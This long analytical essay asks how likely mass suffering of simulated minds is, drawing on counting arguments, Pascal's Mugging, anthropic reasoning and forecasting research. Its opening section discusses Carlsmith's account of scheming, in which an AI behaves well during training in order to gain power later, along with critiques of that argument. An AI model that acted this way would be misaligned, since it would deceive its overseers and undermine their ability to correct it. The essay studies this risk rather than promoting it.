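Shmi inferred a low probability from a small share of possible minds, while other people, in a dispute about deceptive AI, infer a high probability from a large share. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether an AI might behave well during training just so that it can gain power later, which he calls scheming. To scheme, an AI would have to know it was in training, care about something beyond the current training task, and expect its good behaviour to bring it power later.

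Many goals could lead to scheming. An AI that wanted to cover the Moon in solar panels and one that wanted to write endless poetry would both have a reason to give good answers until nobody could stop them. An AI that scores equally well without scheming needs a more specific goal. So there are, in some sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers among high-scoring AIs. On the strict version of the counting argument, training will therefore probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it.

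Belrose and Pope parody the counting argument in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, using a neural network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of rules that give some answer to every pair is 19,999^100,000,000, which has about 430 million digits. Most of the rules that fit all 992 examples give wrong answers almost everywhere else, and the share that gets even half of the remaining problems right is so small that standard mathematical software rounds it to zero. By the logic of the counting argument, the network should never have learned to add.

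Ordinary training can avoid rules that fail on new examples, even though networks are able to represent them. Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on new ones. These networks got almost all the training examples right but less than 53% of the new ones, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training produced a network that got 98.5% of the new examples right, although many of the bad solutions were close by. Training therefore strongly favours some solutions over others that are far more numerous.

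Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. If one counts programs instead of the rules they carry out, simple rules get more weight, because a program for a simple rule has more bits left over that can take any value. This count predicts that networks will learn to add, so the parody no longer works. Byrnes thinks the count still supports the worry about scheming, because a program that takes its goal from whatever happens to be in memory is simple to describe, and almost any goal it picked up that way would be bad.

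Another commenter doubted that the number of possibilities matters once they are weighted by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, yet an observer can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. The commenter also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. The AI learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem. Many other wrong goals would also have fitted the new training data, but the AI didn't learn them.

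Carlsmith agrees that selection can overcome a huge imbalance in numbers, even 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of training halved the schemers' advantage, 100 steps would remove it. He also finds reasons for and against expecting training to lead to scheming step by step. Goals don't obviously come with time limits, so an AI could easily end up caring about the distant future. But training penalises such a goal whenever it makes the AI give up reward now for something later.

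Shmi's argument and Carlsmith's strict counting argument should meet the same standard. We can infer how common a trait will be from its share of possible minds only if the process that makes minds weights them roughly as the count does. Shmi's argument fails badly because it counts all Turing machines, and no one makes minds by picking Turing machines at random. Carlsmith's argument does somewhat better because it counts only systems that would score well in training. But the addition example shows that equal weights can be wildly wrong even within that group, and nobody has measured the weights that training gives to different goals.

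Someone who rejects Shmi's argument because minds aren't random draws therefore can't rely on the sheer number of possible schemers to predict deception.

Rejecting a counting argument also doesn't prove its opposite. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, a claim that needs evidence about training. They offer some, such as that networks tend to learn rules whose output changes little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. This is the right kind of evidence, but they only sketch it, and it seems too weak to support a figure as low as 0.1%. Similarly, wedrifid's objection removes Shmi's reason for thinking that tortured sims are improbable but doesn't support DanielLC's "100%".

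## What one observer can infer about enormous numbers of victims

People can also use facts about themselves to argue about enormous numbers of minds. One argument starts from how rarely anyone decides the fate of billions, and another from the fact that the person reasoning is not being tortured. Both are tempting when evidence is scarce, because neither requires knowing who might build sims or why.

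### A threat that outgrows its description

Suppose the stranger in *Pascal's Mugging* demands five dollars to spare 3^^^3 simulated people. Someone who multiplies the number of victims by the probability that the threat is real should pay unless that probability is below about 1 in 3^^^3. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but that still leaves a probability far above this threshold.

A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. Under the universal distribution, a hypothesis that takes 20 bits to state has a prior probability of about one in a million. Yudkowsky examined how far this helps in a later post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If the stranger threatens 10^100 people, a sceptic can answer that fully describing the stranger's powers would take more than 332 bits. The prior probability would then be below 2^(−332), or about 10^(−100), so the expected number of victims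 would be less than one.

If the stranger threatens 10^(10^100) people instead, the same answer requires a description more than 10^100 bits long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a program that simulates 10^(10^100) people needs hardly more code than one that simulates 10^100, because only the number of repetitions has to change. The universal distribution penalises programs for their length, regardless of how much time or memory they take to run.

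Some readers of *Pascal's Mugging* thought the opposite possibility cancels the threat, since the stranger might kill the victims only if somebody pays. Yudkowsky replied that the two possibilities would have to cancel exactly. People carry out their threats a little more often than they do the opposite, and with 3^^^3 lives at stake, even a one-in-a-trillion difference between the two probabilities would settle the decision.

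### One decisive person among N

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a better answer in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*. He argued that scenarios in which a great many people get hurt should have little correlation with what any random person claims to be able to cause. Yudkowsky later called this idea a leverage penalty.

Suppose that the fates of N people depend on one person's decision. There are then at least N + 1 people, and only one of them decides. Someone who knew only that they were one of these people would have a chance of 1/(N + 1) of being the decisive one, which is almost exactly 1/N when N is large. Let q be the probability that the world contains such a decision at all. The probability that it does and that a particular person has to make it is about q/N, so the expected number of lives that this person saves by paying is

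N × (q/N) = q.

For ten billion victims, N is 10^10 and the penalty is 1 in 10 billion. If q is one in a million, the expected number of lives saved is one-millionth, compared with 10,000 without the penalty. If the stranger raises the threat to 10^20 victims, the expected number with the penalty stays the same, so the stranger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Yudkowsky's version lets several people share the decision, which multiplies the result by a constant, but the result still doesn't depend on N.

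The penalty isn't enough by itself. The stranger could have threatened any number of people, and if each of these infinitely many possibilities adds the same q to the expected number of lives, the total is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the two penalties, so that q shrinks as the hypothesis gets more complicated.

Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, gives a more concrete reason for the penalty. A universe with enough computing power for N people probably also contains many people who meet liars and pranksters, or who dream or hallucinate a mugging. If their number grows in proportion to N, only about k/N of the people who hear such a threat hear a real one, for some constant k. But this explanation depends on a guess about the other universe, whose owner might simulate N victims and no fake muggers.

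### A portal in the sky

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky objects that the penalty can make someone ignore overwhelming evidence. In his example, the stranger offers to save 10^(10^100) people for five dollars, then tears open a burning portal in the sky while people in the next street scream. Someone applying the leverage penalty still doesn't believe the stranger. Overcoming the penalty would take an experience 10^(10^100) times more likely if the stranger was honest than if not. No experience is such strong evidence, because a brain malfunction could produce the same one with a probability far above 1 in 10^(10^100).

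A few days later, a colleague shows the same person some simple equations that fit all the astronomical data. If they are right, humanity's descendants will be able to create 10^(10^100) people, whose existence depends on what people do today. The person rejects the equations solely because of this implication.

The objection is weak when the numbers are smaller. Overcoming a penalty of 1 in 10 billion takes about 33 bits of evidence, as much as a self-declared psychic would provide by correctly calling 33 coin tosses in a row. A technician who remembers years of work at a company, holds the only key to its computer and can inspect the ten billion sims on it may well have evidence that strong. Yudkowsky makes the same point about humanity. If the reachable universe could support 10^80 centuries of life, and its future depends on the 10^11 or so humans who have lived on Earth, the prior probability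 of being one of those humans is around 10^(−68). Overcoming that takes only about 226 bits, and looking around a room on Earth provides more than enough, unless a great many sims see the same room.

This also answers a complaint in *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net. It argues that, under the penalty, people should start out giving humanity perhaps one chance in hundreds of billions of doing anything about global warming, since a solution would affect everyone born in the coming centuries. They might start with odds that low, but they would soon raise them after learning which century they live in.

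For 3^^^3 lives, Yudkowsky considers two other replies. One is that a person can pay without believing the stranger. If the portal is a billion times more likely when the stranger is honest, the probability rises from 1 in 3^^^3 to a billion in 3^^^3, and the expected number of lives saved is a billion. The decision to pay then depends on the strength of the evidence, not the size of the number. Yudkowsky finds this a little too clever, because the person pays while still practically certain that it will do no good.

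He prefers to say that anyone who saw the portal should conclude that the original prior was wrong, and he admits that this is logically incoherent. The incoherence is serious. If the chance of ever seeing such a portal is one in a billion, and a person who saw it would then give the stranger a 1% chance of honesty, the probability today must be at least

10^(−9) × 10^(−2) = 10^(−11),

which is incomparably larger than 1 in 3^^^3. Yudkowsky's defence is that people with limited powers of reasoning may revise a prior when they really see the evidence, though not when somebody merely asks them to imagine it. But a person who has imagined the portal and knows how they would react has already done the reasoning. Yudkowsky himself described the problem as wide open.

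People can also refuse to pay without thinking the threat is extremely unlikely. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* discusses a cap on how much any outcome can matter to someone. Beyond that cap, more victims make no difference to the decision. This creates problems, since someone who had reached the cap would have no reason to do anything more. But if people's concern is capped, we can't tell from their refusal to pay how likely they think a threat is. Someone who would never give the stranger a cent might think it quite likely that sims will suffer.

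### Deciding their fate or doubting their existence

The leverage penalty concerns the chance of being the decisive person, not the chance that the victims exist. The two belong to different factors in

P(victims exist and I decide their fate) = P(victims exist) × P(I decide their fate, if they exist).

Suppose there is a 30% chance that ten billion sims will one day suffer because of a single person's decision. Before looking at any evidence about their own position, a particular person has at most about 3 chances in 100 billion of being the one who decides, but this doesn't lower the 30% chance that the suffering happens. If the suffering instead results from thousands of small choices by engineers, no one person decides the outcome, so there is no claim of unusual influence to penalise. Shmi was also asking how likely sim torture is, not deciding whether to give someone five dollars, and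 a person with no influence over sim torture can ask the same question.

The number of minds does matter when somebody is already sure of their own importance. In *Doomsday rings twice*, Mogensen (2019) considers the view that people alive today have unusual power over the future, because humanity can now destroy itself but hasn't yet spread to other planets. Suppose 10 billion people live in this dangerous period. They make up 10% of humanity if 100 billion people ever live, but only 0.01% if 100 trillion do. Someone who starts out thinking the larger future is 95% likely gives it odds of 19 to 1. If they then take into account that they live in the dangerous period, and treat themselves as a random draw from all humans, they have to multiply those odds by one thousandth. The probability of the larger future falls to about 1.9%.

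Mogensen points out that we can avoid this gloomy conclusion by becoming much less confident that we can affect the long-run future. A campaigner who feels uniquely placed to protect 10^20 future sims has the same choice between expecting far fewer sims and claiming far less influence over them, and the argument gives no reason to prefer either.

### What an untortured person can infer

Mogensen's calculation uses the self-sampling assumption, under which people reason as if they were picked at random from all the observers in their reference class. An observer here is any mind that could wonder about its own position. The rival self-indication assumption also weights a world's prior probability in proportion to the number of observers it contains.

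Suppose a fair coin decides whether one person wakes up in a white room or nine people wake up in nine identical white rooms. Someone who wakes in one of these rooms and knows the set-up has to estimate the chance that there is only one person. On the self-sampling assumption, it is still 50%, because everyone sees the same white walls under either outcome. On the self-indication assumption, it is 10%, because the other outcome contains nine times as many people who could be having this experience.

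Now suppose that someone considers two worlds equally likely on all other evidence. In the grim world 90% of observers are tortured, and in the mild world 1% are. Each world contains 1,000 observers. The person notices that they themselves are not in agony, which had a 10% chance in the grim world and a 99% chance in the mild one. The probability of the grim world is therefore

(0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 9.2%.

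Both assumptions give this answer when the totals are equal, but they disagree when the totals differ.

| Untortured observers in the grim world | Untortured observers in the mild world | Grim world, self-sampling | Grim world, self-indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 | 990 of 1,000 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 100,000 of 1,000,000 | 990 of 1,000 | 9.2% | 99.0% |
| 990 of 9,900 | 990 of 1,000 | 9.2% | 50% |

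In the second row, the self-indication assumption first makes the grim world a thousand times more likely because it has a thousand times as many observers. Noticing that one is untortured then makes it about ten times less likely, so the odds are roughly 100 to 1 in favour of the grim world. An untortured person should therefore be almost certain of living in the grim world under this assumption, but fairly sure of living in the mild one under the other.

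The last row most closely matches the dispute about sims. Today's humans exist whether or not anyone tortures programs a century from now, so both worlds contain the same 990 untortured people, and the grim one also contains victims. Under the self-indication assumption, only the number of untortured people counts, so the extra victims don't change the odds.

On the self-sampling assumption, being an ordinary human can be absurdly strong evidence against enormous numbers of victims. Suppose that 10^11 humans live ordinary lives and that there is an even chance that 10^20 tortured sims will exist later. If the sims exist, only about one observer in a billion is an ordinary human. An ordinary human should therefore lower the probability of the sims from one half to about one in a billion. But the same calculation counts just as strongly against 10^20 happy sims or 10^20 humans in other galaxies,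 without using any facts about computers or spaceships. It is a version of the doomsday argument, which infers from how early we were born that humanity will probably end soon. Mogensen remarks that very few people find that argument persuasive.

Tomasik's *Anthropics without Reference Classes* quotes with approval Hanson's objection that people usually know things that show they are not random picks. The editor of a fashion magazine, for example, has reason to think that the fashions they hear about are still becoming popular. Likewise, someone who reads about simulated minds before anyone can build one knows that they live early on, however many sims come later.

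The self-indication assumption exactly cancels the doomsday argument, but it has an awkward consequence. In an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, physicists have narrowed the possible laws of nature to two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times likelier.

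Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, still prefers the self-indication assumption and thinks we should consider accepting the philosopher's conclusion. He finds the alternative, the self-sampling assumption, worse. Under it, for example, a person could have reason to expect a rolling boulder to leap out of a puppy's way just because they firmly intend to create a great many observers if it doesn't. Neither assumption is reliable enough to support a conclusion about sims that the other contradicts.

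### Whether tortured sims belong in the reference class

The 9.2% in the table depends on including tortured minds in the same reference class as the person reasoning. If they are excluded, everyone in the class is untortured in both worlds, so finding oneself untortured is no evidence for either world, and the self-sampling answer is 50% in every row.

Carlsmith gives a cleaner example of the same problem. God tosses a fair coin and creates one human and nine chimpanzees if it lands heads, or ten humans if it lands tails. A human created this way should put the chance of heads at 1 in 11 if they count the chimpanzees as possible selves, and at 1 in 2 if they count only humans. The self-indication assumption gives 1 in 11 either way, which is a point in its favour.

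Bostrom accepts that the choice of reference class may always be partly subjective, as the choice of a prior is. According to Mogensen, he trusts conclusions from the self-sampling assumption only if they hold under very weak assumptions about the reference class. The inference from not being tortured does not meet this condition, because it depends entirely on whether the class includes the victims.

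Mogensen isn't persuaded by this kind of objection, because anyone who learns from frequencies has to choose a reference class. That is true, but an insurer can check whether smoking or age better predicts when customers die, whereas nobody can check whether a program in agony was one of the observers a person might have been.

Tomasik wants to do without such reference classes and reason from everything a person knows. Researchers predicting how long a couple's marriage will last use data about other couples because they don't have enough about that couple. With more data, they would narrow the group to couples of the same age, education and country, and eventually to couples almost identical to the one they are studying. On this view, people should spread their credence only over observers they can't distinguish from themselves, which Bostrom calls the minimal reference class. Someone sitting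 in a comfortable chair with a cup of tea can easily tell that they are not a prisoner in a virtual cell, so their minimal reference class excludes the prisoners.

This is the more convincing choice because it doesn't require people to decide which strangers they could have been, but it isn't a finished theory. In a later addition to the essay, Tomasik calls most of its earlier reasoning partly confused. He recommends that people think of themselves as all of their copies at once and use ordinary prior probabilities to judge between hypotheses. On that approach, too, a person's own comfort is no evidence about how many other minds are in pain.

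The result also depends on the definition of torture. If our own world counts as a torture sim, as stcredzero suggested, the observation in the example changes from "I am not tortured" to "I am tortured". With equal totals, the probability of the grim world then rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.01), or about 98.9%.

### If the person reasoning is a sim

An observer's own condition would be more informative about sims if the observer were a sim. Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument gives a reason to take that possibility seriously. He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in one second, using less than a millionth of its processing power. Even a few civilisations that ran such simulations could therefore produce far more simulated people than real ones. If most people with experiences like ours are simulated, we probably are too.

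The weak point is the "if", because a person inside a simulation has seen nothing of the real world and can't know how many sims it contains. Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, avoids this problem by asking what a person should expect if they are not simulated, since ordinary evidence then describes the real world. His argument also requires only a high expected ratio of sims to real people, which is possible even if it is quite likely that nobody ever runs a simulation.

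In his example, people who are not simulated have a 90% chance of living in a world without sims like them and a 10% chance of living in one with 100 such sims for each real person. The expected ratio of sims to real people is 0.1 × 100, or 10. If being a real person in the first world gets 9 units of probability and being a real person in the second gets 1, then being a sim in the second gets 100. The person is therefore at least ten times as likely to be a sim as not, although sims seemed improbable at the start.

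Thomas counts only people who live on something close to 21st-century Earth. He chooses this class for convenience and doesn't claim it is the correct one. Similarly, a smoker might start from the lung cancer rate among smokers and then ask whether anything else they know changes the estimate. A broad class leaves out more of what a person knows about themselves, while a very narrow one captures almost all of it but may contain few sims or none.

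The same trade-off limits what we could learn about torture. If Thomas is right, an ordinary person's life is probably a sample of how somebody treats sims, but only sims whose makers wanted something like ordinary life. We can infer very little from it about how other kinds of sims are treated, such as the prisoner in the virtual cell or the distressed power-grid controller.

Thomas also rejects the common idea that people who discovered a laboratory running quadrillions of sims should conclude that they are probably sims themselves. If a real civilisation runs 100 simulated worlds and each of those runs 100 more, about 99% of all worlds contain no simulations, so finding some could even be evidence of living in the real one. For Shmi's purposes, though, such a laboratory would be more useful than any argument from the observer's own position, because anyone could go in and look at how the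 sims were doing.

### The small probabilities these arguments support

The leverage penalty supports the claim that, before considering any evidence, a given person is very unlikely to have sole power over ten billion lives. The penalty and an observer's lack of pain both concern minds that actually exist, so neither supports Shmi's claim that tortured minds are a tiny part of all possible programs.

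The observer's lack of pain supports, at most, the conclusion that tortured minds are not the great majority of all observers, and only for someone who accepts the self-sampling assumption and includes the victims in the reference class. Even then, it is very weak evidence against a smaller share. Suppose there are two possible worlds, each with a trillion minds. In the first, 1% of the minds, or ten billion, are tortured, and in the second, none are. An untortured observer who starts by giving each world a 50% probability should lower the probability of the first only to 0.99 / 1.99, or about 49.7%.

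## Estimating the probability of a horrifying scenario step by step

People can infer very little about the odds of mass simulated suffering from their own situation, so they have to estimate them from how sims might arise. In MinibearRex's thread, Shmi said that nobody should worry about sim torture without "at least a ballpark estimate with a few sigma confidence interval".

Sigma is the standard deviation, a measure of how far off an estimate is likely to be. Suppose someone's best guess is 1 in 10,000 and one sigma is a factor of 100. Two sigmas in each direction give a range from 1 in 100 million to 100%. Anyone could satisfy Shmi's rule by giving a range this wide, but it would exclude almost no probabilities.

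### Whether to wait for an estimate

The lack of a probability estimate isn't evidence that the probability is low, just as a lack of testing isn't evidence that a chemical is safe. The rule still has some appeal, because people can invent horrors without limit and can't worry about all of them.

Someone who does nothing about a risk is also assuming something about its odds. Suppose a $20 smoke alarm would prevent $200,000 of damage if a fire broke out. On average, the alarm pays for itself if the chance of a fire is above 1 in 10,000. A homeowner who refuses to buy one because nobody has calculated the chance for that particular house is acting as if it were below 1 in 10,000.

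People already estimate the probability of some horrifying events. The Early Warning Project, on the website of the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum, asks a pool of participants for numerical estimates of the risk of mass atrocities, which are rare and hard to predict. It cites a four-year experiment in forecasting world events as evidence that such estimates add useful information. Unlike mass atrocities, however, sim torture has no past cases for forecasters to study.

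*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) discusses an example that suggests a better rule than Shmi's. Nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world, but nobody knows of a plausible way it could happen, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities balance out. A scenario deserves an estimate once somebody can describe a plausible way for it to happen that depends on what people do. Sim torture meets this condition, since cruel operators and careless companies could both cause it if programs can suffer, so it is worth spending an afternoon on an estimate before deciding whether to worry.

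### Defining the event and dividing it into steps

An estimate needs a definition clear enough that two people who knew all the facts would agree on whether the event had happened. For example:

*By 2100, at least a billion sims, each able to suffer about as much as a human, are suffering severely at the same time.*

The threshold of a billion matters as much as the wording. If the threshold were one sim, the question would be close to the one DanielLC seems to have answered. A billion victims would be a catastrophe, but far too few to count as an s-risk.

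The event can happen only if four things are true, so its probability is a product:

P(event) = P(programs can suffer)
× P(somebody builds such sims by 2100, if programs can suffer)
× P(at least a billion exist at once by 2100, if somebody builds them)
× P(at least a billion suffer severely at once, if that many exist).

People easily confuse the overall chance of a step with its chance if the earlier steps happen. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible and a 73% chance that somebody will ever create one. Multiplying these to get 66% counts the same doubt twice, because the 73% already allows for the possibility that digital minds can't exist. If they are possible, the chance that somebody will create one is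 about 0.73 / 0.90, or 81%. This is approximate, since the two medians may come from different people.

Long chains of steps can also make almost anything look improbable. Ten steps with a probability of 80% each give a combined probability of about 11%. So each step should be something the event can't happen without.

For the last step, the estimator should list the ways a large population of sims might avoid severe suffering in as much detail as the ways it might suffer severely, because detailing only one side shifts the estimate. The residual category, "anything else", needs two probabilities, one that it happens and one that it would involve the event if it did. Someone who leaves out the second implicitly assumes that every unlisted outcome is harmless. If "anything else" gets 10% and half of it would involve a billion suffering sims, it adds 5 percentage points.

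Finally, the estimator should repeat the calculation with the lowest and highest inputs that an informed person could defend, and report both results.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. Ord and his co-authors write the full probability as

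P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

P(X|A) is the probability of X if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is its probability if the argument is flawed. Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it does. The probability is then

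(10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 1.001 × 10^−6,

or just over one in a million. The reader's estimate is a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

The chance that the report has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction of lithium-7. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.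 As for calculation, hospital staff seem to get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic.

Their main example is the risk from particle accelerators. One analysis put the chance that the RHIC accelerator would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the safety argument. Part of it relied on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but nobody would be around to notice if it hadn't. They repaired the argument and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year. A flawed safety argument therefore doesn't show that the danger is real, because the probability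 of disaster given the flaw, P(X|not A), may still be tiny.

The formula is a weighted average of P(X|A) and P(X|not A), so it moves any estimate P(X|A) towards P(X|not A). An estimate of one in a billion will nearly always rise, since it has almost no room to fall. An estimate near certainty will nearly always fall because it can barely go higher. An estimate of around 10% may hardly change.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Chance of a flaw | Probability if flawed | Corrected estimate |
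|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^30 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| 10% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.99% |
| Practically 100% | 30% | 1% | 70.3% |

The top row could describe someone who accepts Shmi's "tiny speck" argument but admits an even chance that it is wrong. The enormous number then doesn't affect the answer, which comes entirely from what the person would believe without the argument. The bottom row could describe someone who gives DanielLC's "100%" but somewhat doubts that programs can suffer. All the inputs are invented except those for the report.

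Choosing P(X|not A) is the hardest part, and according to the paper that proposed the formula, people often have very little idea what it should be. A pessimist can get a frightening answer just by setting it high. Additional arguments help if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Two arguments that both assume programs can't feel pain give much less protection, because both could fail if that assumption is wrong.

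Ord and his co-authors also apply their reasoning to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate rises to about one in ten million.

### How people estimate very small probabilities

People who fill in these formulas have to distinguish one in a hundred from one in a million, and researchers know little about how well anyone does this. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future) estimated the risks of global disasters.

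The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%. Individuals disagreed far more than these medians suggest. Among superforecasters, the highest estimate of the chance of extinction caused by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest.

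People forecasting existential risk hardly changed their minds over months of discussion, even with prizes for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views and faced little risk of soon being embarrassed by events.

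The format of a question can affect the answer more than expertise does. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes an experiment with several hundred members of the public. Participants first gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The researchers then showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median answers fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

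This doesn't show that the lower answers are better. When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. They may have meant only "extremely unlikely" rather than a specific number. The second question also asked for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages, so the examples may not be the only cause of the drop. An employee of the institute expected experts and superforecasters to be less sensitive to the format, but as of Karger's interview nobody had tested this.

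Examples can help when the answer is known. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She guessed less than one in a million. After he told her that the chance of dying from lightning is about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 he gave as correct. A single guess proves little, but researchers can ask many such questions to find out which formats make people more accurate. They can't do this with extinction, because if a one-in-a-billion event doesn't happen, nobody learns whether 1% or one in a million was the better estimate.

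The tournament also included short-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares predictions with events for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both underestimated progress in AI. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. They also overestimated progress in some areas, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

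Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's answers was considerably more accurate. But people who did well on the short-term questions were about as worried about extinction as the rest, so we can't tell from these results whose long-term estimates to trust.

Anyone estimating the odds of simulated suffering should write each small probability both as a percentage and as "1 in N", and compare it with events of known frequency. Someone who writes "0.4%" for a route to mass suffering might hesitate on seeing it as "1 in 250" and learning that this is 200 times as likely as death from a sting.

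### Picking the worst danger from a list

People often estimate the probabilities of many dangers and then concentrate on the one with the highest estimate. When the estimates are uncertain, the highest one tends to be too high, because a danger is more likely to rank first if its probability has been overestimated. This is called the optimizer's curse.

Suppose that ten dangers each have a true probability of 1 in 10,000, and that each estimate is equally likely to be correct, ten times too high or ten times too low. The chance that at least one estimate is ten times too high is 1 − (2/3)^10, or about 98%. The highest estimate will therefore almost always be a tenfold overestimate, even though each estimate was as likely to be too low as too high. The lowest estimate will usually be too low for the same reason.

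The remedy is to move extreme estimates towards what is typical for such dangers, and to move the most uncertain estimates furthest. Suppose the true probabilities of a group of dangers centre on one in a million with a standard deviation of one power of ten, and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of two powers of ten. If both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an estimate should keep only 1² / (1² + 2²), or one fifth, of its distance from the centre. An estimate of 1% is four powers of ten above one in a million, so it should be lowered to 0.8 powers of ten above it, or about 1 in 160,000.

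This correction requires knowing the typical probability of a speculative catastrophe, which nobody knows. It also applies only to estimates that someone chose because they were high. Estimates about tortured sims may well belong in that group, since people who discuss the far future have considered many horrors and mostly talk about the ones that seemed worst.

Estimating each danger correctly doesn't settle how to divide effort among them. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) studied this problem in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, for dangers that could each end humanity. Humanity has to survive all of them, so its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one. If it has a 4% chance of surviving one danger and a 40% chance of surviving another, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the first gives an overall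 chance of 0.09 × 0.40 = 3.6% and the second gives 0.04 × 0.80 = 3.2%.

Across the experiments, 2,072 people divided imaginary budgets among projects to reduce such risks. In the first experiment, each person divided $100 million among three risks. People correctly spent more where the money would reduce risk more, but they spread it too evenly and spent too little on the disasters that humanity was least likely to survive. Wording the problem in terms of survival didn't remove the error.

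The result matters less for small risks. When the chance of surviving each danger is above 99%, removing a tenth of a percentage point from either of two risks has almost the same effect, so the money should go wherever it removes the most risk. The product rule also doesn't fit suffering very well. Humanity can go extinct only once, but if one group of sims is already suffering, a second group still adds victims. People who want to reduce suffering should compare how much of it each project is expected to prevent, which depends on the number of victims as well as the probability.

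### A worked estimate with invented numbers

An optimist and a pessimist can now estimate the chance that a billion sims will be suffering severely at once by 2100. Their inputs are all hypothetical. They start with the last step and ask what would happen if at least a billion sims capable of suffering existed.

| What happens if at least a billion such sims exist | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
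| Fewer than a billion suffer severely, because most sims enjoy their lives | 50% | 25% |
| Fewer than a billion do, because most sims feel little either way | 30% | 20% |
| Fewer than a billion do, because laws or designers prevent it | 14.5% | 20% |
| A billion or more do, as a by-product of useful work | 0.4% | 20% |
| A billion or more do, through cruelty or error | 0.1% | 5% |
| Anything else | 5% | 10% |

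The optimist thinks a tenth of "anything else" would involve a billion suffering sims, and the pessimist thinks half of it would. The optimist therefore gives the last step a probability of 0.4% + 0.1% + 0.5% = 1%, and the pessimist gives it 20% + 5% + 5% = 30%. Half of the optimist's 1% comes from possibilities that nobody has named.

| Step | Optimist | Pessimist | Pessimist's figure divided by optimist's |
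|---|---|---|---|
| Programs can suffer | 20% | 90% | 4.5 |
| Somebody builds such sims by 2100 | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| At least a billion exist at once by 2100 | 20% | 80% | 4 |
| At least a billion suffer severely at once | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| All four | 0.012% | 17% | 1,440 |

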